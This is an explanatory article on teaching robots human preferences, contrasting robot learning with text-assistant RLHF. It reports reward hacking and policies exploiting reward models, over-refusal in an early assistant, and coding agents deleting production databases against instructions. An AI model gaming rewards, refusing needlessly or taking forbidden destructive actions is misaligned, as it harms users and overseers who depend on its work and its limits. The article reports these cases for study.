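# Teaching Robots Human Preferences When Trial and Error Can Cause Harm

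## Background: robots, rewards and human feedback

Robot learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a robot learns its behaviour, or part of it, from people's examples and reactions instead of from a programmer's rules. A person may show the robot how to do a task, say which of two attempts was better, or push its arm aside while it works, and a learning algorithm uses that input to change what the robot does next. The field is part of the wider study of alignment, which is about making artificial systems pursue the aims that people actually have. One reason alignment is harder with robots is that they make mistakes as they learn, and a moving arm can injure people or break things.

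*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several things a robot arm must do to set a dinner table well: lay out the cutlery properly, handle fragile plates carefully enough not to break them, keep people nearby comfortable (for example, by not pointing knives at them) and work quickly. Some of these goals conflict, since the fastest way to carry a plate is rarely the gentlest.

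### States, actions and policies

The *state* is the current condition of the arm and its surroundings, including the angles of the joints, the positions of the plates and where the guests are sitting. The robot observes part of the state through cameras and joint sensors, then sends its motors a command, called an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose the next action from what it observes. One run of a policy is a *rollout*, and the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an attempt is a *trajectory*. A *reward function* gives each state and action a number, with higher numbers meaning better.

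Add the probabilities that lead from one state and action to the next state, and the result is what Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened before. The quantity to maximise is the expected total reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

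where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The expectation is an average over everything that can happen under the policy, because the same policy may lay a perfect table one evening and drop a cup the next.

*Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error to search for a policy with high expected reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug, with positive reward for getting it closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In the simplest version, the robot learns about the negative reward by breaking mugs. *Exploration* means trying actions with unknown results in order to learn from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei,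 Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the danger with an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

The number of attempts that an algorithm needs therefore matters far more than it does in a computer game. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) treats this number as an ethical constraint wherever each attempt involves physical contact with a person. Proximal policy optimization, a common choice in simulators and for language models, learns only from fresh rollouts of the current policy, so Torne and colleagues judge it too wasteful for real robots and use methods that can reuse older data.

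In many current systems the policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "lay the table for four", into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines the term to exclude networks that only pick from a list of ready-made skills. Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that began as a network for web images and text and then learned to output robot actions as text. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Large ones compute only a few times a second, but the motors need commands tens of times a second, so a VLA for arm work usually outputs a chunk of future actions at once. The arm may therefore still be finishing a motion that the network computed before a guest reached for the bread. VLAs learn mostly by imitating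 human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on deployed robots has become practical at scale only recently.

### What a hand-written reward misses

Suppose an engineer writes the reward by hand, giving one point for each item in its right place and deducting a little for every second that passes. The robot then earns as much for putting a chipped plate in the right place as for an intact one. If the shortest path for a knife runs blade-first past a guest's face, the best-scoring policy takes that path. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else a value of zero. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way.

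The engineer can add a penalty for the vase and another for the blade, but the list has no obvious end, and much of it depends on the house. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) taught preferences to two real robots. Their examples include carrying a glass of water upright and away from electronic devices, and moving heavy items around fragile ones instead of over them. They argue that programming all such preferences beforehand is infeasible because the preferences are hard to anticipate without knowing where and how the robot will work.

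A reward can also have a loophole. Dharna and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and could earn the reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, and conclude from them that large pretrained models have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

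The simplest reward is a person's verdict of success or failure at the end of the task. The person can take everything into account, including the knife. But a single yes or no after a long task gives the learning algorithm very little information about which of the many actions led to that verdict, and Torne and colleagues give this as the reason such rewards scale poorly to harder tasks. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the hand-written reward and uses human preferences to correct it where it scores bad behaviour too highly. The approach that Kaufmann and colleagues describe as dominant instead treats the whole reward as unknown. The robot estimates it from human feedback, and the estimate is called a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour by how well it matches what people want.

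### From a comparison to a number: the Bradley-Terry model

Someone watches two rollouts of the table-setting arm and says that the first was better. This judgement is a *comparison*, and it contains no numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies them through an assumption. Each trajectory $\tau$ has a hidden total reward $R(\tau)$, and the person prefers the first to the second with probability

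$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)}}.$$

If the first trajectory has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73% because only the gap matters, so comparisons can't be used to find where zero lies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to predict who will win.

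Training runs the formula backwards. The person's answers are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model until the answers become as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\log P_{\phi}(\text{preferred}\succ\text{rejected}).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the two rollouts at 2 and 1. If the person prefers the first, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, and the correction is small. If the person prefers the second, the loss is about 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores together with a gradient nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27, in each case the probability the model gave to the answer the person didn't choose). After enough comparisons, the network can also score trajectories that nobody has judged, and reinforcement learning can use those scores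 in place of a hand-written reward.

People also make mistakes, even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and, more importantly, caps every prediction at 95%, so that one careless click cannot badly distort the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues note a separate weakness, which is that the reward model is trained to fit comparisons but then used to train a policy, and a model that fits comparisons well may still lead to a poor policy.

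### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Comparisons are only one way to teach the arm. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many others fit the same mould once one asks what else the person could have done. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and translate each option into robot behaviour $\psi(c)$. The person then chooses according to a Boltzmann model, also known as a noisily rational model:

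$$P(c\mid R,\mathcal{C})=\frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}.$$

Better options are exponentially more likely, but no option is impossible. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. The Bradley-Terry formula is the special case with two options and $\beta=1$; with $\beta=3$, the 73% in the example becomes 95%. Jeon and colleagues call any feedback that fits this description a *reward-rational choice*, and an implicit one if nobody ever listed the options. Four of their cases look like this for the table-setting arm:

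| Feedback | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two rollouts on the screen | The preferred rollout |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory shown |
| Correction by a push | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | The motion so far, then standing still |

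All four are evidence about the same hidden reward, and the robot can combine them with Bayes' rule. For example, suppose two candidate rewards start out equally likely. Under the first, a slow trajectory that offers the knife handle-first is worth 2 and a quick blade-first one is worth 1. The second reverses these values. The person prefers the slow trajectory, a choice that had a 73% chance under the first candidate and a 27% chance under the second, so the robot's belief in the first rises from 50% to 73%. Later a guest pushes the arm so that the blade turns away. If that push is also about 2.7 times as likely under the first candidate, the belief rises to 88%. Multiplying the likelihoods in this way is valid only if the two pieces of feedback are independent given the reward.

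The weak point of this approach is that the robot may be wrong about which options the person had. For example, a person might lay the far side of the table last because it is awkward to reach. A robot that assumes the person could have shown any trajectory will infer that they prefer that order. Lowering $\beta$ allows for random slips, but this error is systematic, and more demonstrations from the same chair would only strengthen it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

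### Rewards with a budget for harm

Some requirements sit badly inside a single total. If a broken plate costs 5 points and the time saved by rough handling earns 6, a reward-maximising robot breaks the plate. A *safety constraint* is a limit on behaviour that must hold however much reward the robot could gain by breaking it. The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It adds a *cost function* $c$, which measures how far a state or action violates the constraint, and a budget $d$:

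$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

In words, the robot maximises expected reward among policies whose expected cost stays within the budget. Because the budget limits only the average cost, a policy can meet it and still break some plates. Suppose each broken plate has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01 per dinner, and there is no discounting. A careful grip never breaks a plate, while a hasty grip earns more reward but breaks one plate in every twenty dinners. The best policy within the budget uses the hasty grip at one dinner in five, chosen at random, which gives an expected cost of exactly $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$ per dinner. Kushwaha and colleagues confirm that optimal policies in such problems may have to randomise.

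A household might accept that arrangement for plates, but it would not for knives near faces. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can stay within the budget on average and still produce isolated unsafe actions. The stricter alternative requires the cost to stay below a limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot's motors, where exceeding the limit once can do irreversible damage. Learning under such constraints is harder and often requires a separate *safety filter* that checks each proposed action. Fine-tuning of VLAs still relies mainly on limiting expected costs. According to *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), this often leaves some violations or makes the robot overcautious. Under either version, someone must supply the cost function, and a hand-written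 cost can have the same gaps as a hand-written reward.

### A short history

Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces numerical rewards with judgements such as "this attempt was better than that one". Two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, introduced it independently in 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Researchers soon applied it to robot arms: in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), the first version of the work by Jain and colleagues, users taught a robot by slightly improving the motions it proposed. Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks in 2017, but with simulated robots and Atari games, where a fall does no damage. With 700 human comparisons per task, their method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks, and 900 queries,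 answered in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Developers of language models then adopted the method, and the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) spread with their work. More recently, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how researchers are adapting preference methods from text models to vision-language-action models (VLAs), for which physical rollouts are expensive and unsafe exploration has physical consequences. Researchers have also trained general reward models for real robots. In *Robometer* (2026), Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained one on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, partly through comparisons. They generated those comparisons automatically, for instance by ranking an expert's demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, and so needed no new answers from people.

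## How teaching a robot differs from training a text assistant

Preference learning spread from simulated robots to language models, which it suited well because a computer can write many answers in the time a robot arm needs to lay one table. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant trained with preference learning at the AI company Anthropic, in enough detail to show where the same method has problems on a robot.

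### Preference training for text

Crowdworkers typed requests to a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, called red-teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the *more* harmful of the two. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Bai and colleagues used such comparisons to fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula.

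Reinforcement learning came next. The language model, now in the role of the policy, answered a prompt, the reward model scored the finished answer, and the algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The workers' conversations supplied 137,000 prompts, and a language model wrote another 369,000. The reward also included a deduction for drifting away from the starting point:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{RM}}-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

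Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty is included because the reward model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the policy lost less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%, and they concede that the penalty may have been unnecessary. Collecting new data helped more. For about five weeks, they updated the models roughly once a week and collected new comparisons of the latest answers. In a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred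 the policy whose training data included these newer comparisons.

Developers have since changed parts of the method. *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used an AI model to judge harm. This reduces the number of human judgements needed, but a robot would still have to make just as many movements, because an AI judge also needs two attempts to compare.

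### What a robot cannot take for granted

Answering each of those 506,000 prompts once takes only computer time. By comparison, the robotics company XDOF tests AI models on six physical workstations with two-armed robots, which together complete 480 trials a day while people label failed grasps and collisions, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). At that rate, 506,000 robot trials, one for each prompt, would take 1,054 days, or nearly three years. A training site could buy more arms or run them at night, and methods that reuse old data need fewer attempts, but each additional attempt still wears out the hardware and takes some of a supervisor's time.

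Bad samples are also easier to discard in text. One worker reads the worse answer, and the conversation continues from the other. In part of the data collection, the model usually wrote 16 answers and a reward model picked the best, so most of the rest never reached a human reader. Red-teaming produces bad answers on purpose. These can upset workers, and Bai and colleagues warned theirs about the content, but the equivalent for the table-setting arm would be to provoke it into swinging a knife at a guest and then ask which of two swings was more dangerous. Yet the reward model needs some bad examples. If every trajectory in the data is gentle, the comparisons contain no direct evidence about how much people mind rough ones. Somebody therefore has to carry out the bad option under controlled conditions, simulate it, or leave it out and accept that the reward model will have to extrapolate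 where mistakes matter most.

A robot's surroundings are also harder to reset than a text prompt. A developer can give a language model exactly the same prompt twice, so any difference between the answers comes from the model. The arm's second rollout begins with the table as the first one left it. Someone has to put the cutlery back, never in quite the same position, so a person comparing the two rollouts may partly be judging the difference in starting positions. A plate broken in the first rollout can't be put back at all. Simulators hide this problem. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested how well general language models control robots, and reset the simulation between attempts at balancing. Only a few models ever balanced a robot robustly at the first attempt. On real hardware, many of the earlier attempts would have been falls.

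Berman and colleagues also paused the simulator while the model generated its output, so the robot's situation stayed fixed, as a text assistant's prompt does. Without the pause, a robot that was tipping over would keep falling. The researchers estimate that direct control of a legged robot in real time needs about 83 commands a second, while the language models could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

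### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A text assistant that is unsure can decline to answer. Bai and colleagues found that models learned to do this too readily. At an earlier stage of their project, many policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers traced the problem partly to the red-teaming data, in which workers had always picked the more harmful answer. From this data the model could learn what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request, and a flat refusal scored well. Excessive refusal makes an assistant less useful and can leave someone without help they need, but declining is a tolerable fallback for most requests.

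For some robots, standing still is a tolerable fallback too. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when a person enters their operating area, although its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. But stopping can itself cause harm when a robot arm is holding a hot pan over someone's lap or a car is in the fast lane of a motorway. Even in a factory, Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* notes, abrupt full stops can damage equipment.

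Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that idling driverless Waymo cars ran out of battery during holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. In November 2026, another Waymo car became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, the crossing gates were already down when the car reversed through one to get clear, damaging it. There is no report of a collision with a train. Either of two obvious rules, "if in doubt, stop" or "never drive through a barrier", would have kept the car on the tracks.

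George Pappas, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that chatbots can treat some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, as dangerous everywhere, whereas a request to pour hot water is harmless if there is a mug underneath and dangerous if there is a hand. A robot therefore has to consider its surroundings when judging a request. It also needs a way of declining that suits those surroundings, such as setting the pan down on the nearest heatproof surface. Preference data can teach this only if people sometimes compare two ways of declining, not just finished attempts at the task.

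### Ninety-nine per cent

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Reducing that to one mistake a day would require 99.99% accuracy, and one mistake a year would require about 99.99997%. Most mistakes are harmless, but if one in a thousand hurts somebody, the 99% robot injures a person every ten days on average.

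Errors also accumulate within a task. If laying the table takes 100 movements, and each has an independent 99% chance of going right, the arm has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of finishing without a slip. Its actual success rate would be higher because it can often recover from a slip, for instance by grasping the fork again, though not from dropping a glass.

Proving reliability is also slow. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one trial in 10,000 fails, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. At XDOF's rate of 480 trials a day, that takes two months, and strictly speaking the count restarts whenever further training changes the policy.

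Text assistants also make many mistakes, and they have far more users than any robot, but a bad answer usually does harm only if a person reads it and decides to act on it. This safeguard has limits. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* cites a case now in litigation, in which Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home, but if a robot had been sent instead, no person would have been there to abandon the plan.

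### Problems that carry over

Many problems in preference training affect text assistants and robots alike. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Workers often preferred answers containing broken web links because they rarely checked them. Someone judging a video of the table-setting arm similarly can't check its grip force, because the camera doesn't show it. A person may also have no clear answer to give. Torne and colleagues note that if one rollout is faster and the other is safer, it is unclear which is better overall.

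Policies also exploit reward models in both settings. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against the first model and used the second as an independent check. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two models gave the policy similar scores. After that, the first model scored it higher than the second did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the first model. The check is imperfect because both models can make the same mistake. In one test, the researchers' reward models scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

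For text assistants, the weekly routine described above corrects the errors that a policy can exploit in the reward model. People compare the newest policy's answers, and the reward model is trained on their comparisons. The same routine can be used for a robot, but someone has to run the newest policy on the machine when it may have started to exploit the reward model. A text assistant at that stage produces odd answers, which crowdworkers can mark down. A robot arm might break a wine glass by squeezing it too hard, because the reward model doesn't account for grip force.

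### Do software agents have the same problem?

Many language models now run commands on computers as well as writing text, and some of those commands destroy things. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses, along with the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and that its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Earlier, in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described how an agent from the software company Replit had wiped a live database, with data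 on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

These cases show that mistakes can be hard to undo in software as well as in the physical world. But the PocketOS case also shows what software engineers can do about it. Jer Crane, the company's founder, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single call erase the data without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the agent had more access than it needed. All three faults have ordinary remedies. The deletion was also partly reversible. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of getting involved, though a full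 reconstruction was likely to take weeks.

A robot has fewer such remedies. A developer can copy a database and let an agent practise on the copy, which responds to a delete command much as the original would. The closest substitute for a copy of a kitchen is a simulator, which only approximates it. An agent that waits for confirmation usually leaves the database as it was, but a robot that stops to wait while moving a hot pan is still holding it in the air, and a burned hand cannot be restored from a backup. The objection therefore changes where the dividing line falls but does not remove it. Software agents share the robot's problem of irreversible errors, which has a theory of its own, but they keep much of the text assistant's freedom to rehearse and to wait.

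### Language models that control robots

The two kinds of system are also merging, as Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but left the movements to other software. RT-2, the first VLA, followed a year later and was trained on 130,000 robot demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to.

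Language models have quickly become better at controlling robots. By November 2026, general language models held the first two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every dedicated robot model, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On XDOF's 16 tasks with real arms, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models as controllers for a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, but all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

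This development weakens one part of the contrast. In the humanoid test, each model had just five practice episodes per task and carried over only the notes and code it had written. A model that learns to handle a new body from five attempts does not need three years of rollouts to become competent. It is less clear whether it also learns what people want from so little practice, because the test mostly scores outcomes, such as whether the dish rests in the rack, and a model could score well while behaving in ways that alarm the people nearby.

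The other differences remain, because a robot's output is physical movement. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Berman and colleagues consider that much less of a problem for an arm bolted to a bench than for a legged robot, which has to keep its balance. Failures also have physical consequences from the first attempt. At a success rate of 41.2%, a day of 480 trials on XDOF's workstations includes about 282 failures, and someone has to clear up after each of them.

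## Learning from demonstrations

A robot that started with random movements would fail far more often than the language models on XDOF's arms, and if it were holding a knife, those failures could injure someone. Human demonstrations give it a better start. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that learning from demonstrations removes the need for exploration. They add that in practice it takes less data than reinforcement learning and is often much more stable.

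### Collecting demonstrations

A person can demonstrate a task by guiding a robot arm through it by hand (*kinesthetic teaching*), steering the arm from a distance with a controller (*teleoperation*), or acting the task out in virtual reality. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that arms with many joints are hard to operate. A demonstration may therefore be clumsier than the person intended.

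The method of demonstration matters a great deal in delicate work. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making a robot arm peel cucumbers, with ten attempts each. Two of the ten virtual-reality attempts produced an acceptable peel. All ten succeeded with a SpaceMouse, a small controller for moving and turning the knife in any direction, as did all ten in which a person guided the arm by hand. Hand guidance took 14 seconds per peel against 46 for the SpaceMouse, but the SpaceMouse peels scored higher for quality. Replaying a recorded motion never worked, presumably because cucumbers vary in shape. Failed demonstrations also ruin the vegetable, which is one reason large collections of delicate demonstrations are rare.

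### Copying the actions

*Behaviour cloning* turns demonstrations into an ordinary prediction problem. For every recorded state $s_t$, the network must predict the action $a_t$ that the person took, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

When a robot learns from demonstrations, nobody has to define a reward, and the robot need not move until training is over. Lin and colleagues trained policies this way on 50 to 200 peels, then refined them with human ratings of peel quality. The resulting system succeeded in all ten trials each on cucumbers, apples and potatoes. On vegetables and fruit outside the training data, its successes ranged from five in ten trials (courgettes) to nine in ten (pears).

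Cloning is limited because its data contain only the states the demonstrator visited. Suppose the table-setting arm reaches for a fork and stops a centimetre short. The demonstrator never did that, so the network has to extrapolate the next action, and a bad action takes the arm even further from the demonstrated states. Other people can also create states that the demonstrations don't cover. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that has learned to merge from a few examples of polite driving, meets an aggressive driver, and causes an accident by following the examples faithfully.

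Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly these errors can accumulate. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the demonstrations cover, the task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The expected total cost $C$ then satisfies

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^{\ast})+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^{\ast}$ is the demonstrator's policy. The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every step that follows. Take an error rate of one in a thousand, and compare a robot that corrects each mistake at once with one that never gets back on course:

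| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Each doubling of the task's length doubles the errors of the robot that recovers, but nearly quadruples those of the other.

Theorists disagree mainly about when this result applies. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues then showed that growth is only linear for cloning with the logarithmic loss above if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, the robot uses one policy throughout the task, and the network can represent the demonstrator's policy.

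Foster and colleagues' analysis suits text better than robot movement. A language model can reproduce the next word exactly, but a joint angle is a continuous number, so a copy is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with task length. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. In an unstable system, no algorithm that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out this growth. These are worst cases, and in Foster and colleagues' own test with a simulated walking robot, longer tasks did not make the copy worse.

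Better training alone cannot remove the worst case, so the known remedies change the policy or the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines one remedy of each kind. Action chunking commits the policy to several actions at a time, which gives it fewer chances to react to its own errors. VLAs for arm work usually do this already. Exploratory data collection spreads the demonstrations over more states, so that some demonstrations begin slightly off course. In another approach, DAgger, an expert gives the right action for states the robot itself has reached. DAgger helps most when mistakes are easy to correct.

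### How far cloned policies get on real robots

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, trained three VLAs and an older behavior-cloning method, ACT, on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks on a cheap tabletop arm, then tested each policy 20 times per task. The best VLA, π0.5, succeeded in 56% of trials and ACT in 34%. Depending on the policy, 70% to 95% of attempts to move a pen from left to right succeeded, but no policy succeeded more than 10% of the time at putting a pink block on a plate and removing the other blocks.

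The failures largely match what the theory predicts. With both policies, the arm lost or never secured its grip in more than 90% of failed trials, and it repeated the same useless motion in a similar share. It also carried on as if a failed grasp had succeeded in 46% of π0.5's failed trials and 98% of ACT's. Yu and Qiu found that π0.5 recovered 8 of the 26 times something went wrong, and ACT 2 of 31. The arm's loose joints and imprecise motors probably made all of this worse.

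Better hardware does not close the gap. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) used four trained policies to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins with a research-grade arm. The best policy took about seven times as long per item as a person teleoperating the same arm, on a measure that also penalises items the robot lost or left on the table. The difference cannot come from the hardware, because the person used the same gripper and joints.

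Unfamiliar conditions lower success further. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), ACT succeeded in 18% of real trials under the conditions it was trained for and in 8% under changed conditions, though the second set covered only eight of the ten tasks. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that moving the camera or changing the starting position usually hurts general-purpose policies more than changing the lighting. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested such policies on tasks that need everyday physical reasoning, such as picking up a partly hidden object, without first training them on those tasks. None exceeded a 30% success rate on any task. Policies with different designs tended to fail in the same ways, so a second policy would make a poor safety check on the first.

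These numbers show that a robot trained only on demonstrations still makes many of its mistakes on the real machine. They are not a limit for robots in general, since general language models now outrank dedicated robot models.

### Inferring a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the demonstrations would have been a sensible choice. Bıyık and colleagues use the standard assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(\tau)=w\cdot\Phi(\tau)$, where $\Phi(\tau)$ lists the trajectory's features and $w$ their weights. The Boltzmann model then gives the likelihood of a demonstration:

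$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi(\tau')}}.$$

Suppose the arm can carry a knife past a guest along three paths, and the features are the distance from the guest (in tens of centimetres) and the time (in seconds). A careful person has weights of 0.8 for distance and −0.6 for time. A hurried one has weights of 0 and −1. With $\beta=1$, the model predicts these choices:

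| Path | Distance | Time | Careful person | Hurried person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 2 | 21% | 72% |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 58% | 27% |
| Wide detour | 4 | 6 | 21% | 1% |

If the robot initially considers both kinds of person equally likely, one demonstration of the detour raises its belief that the person is careful to 68%, and a second raises it to 82%. The robot can then use the inferred weights to choose actions in a room where nobody has demonstrated anything, whereas a cloned policy has no principled way to choose actions there.

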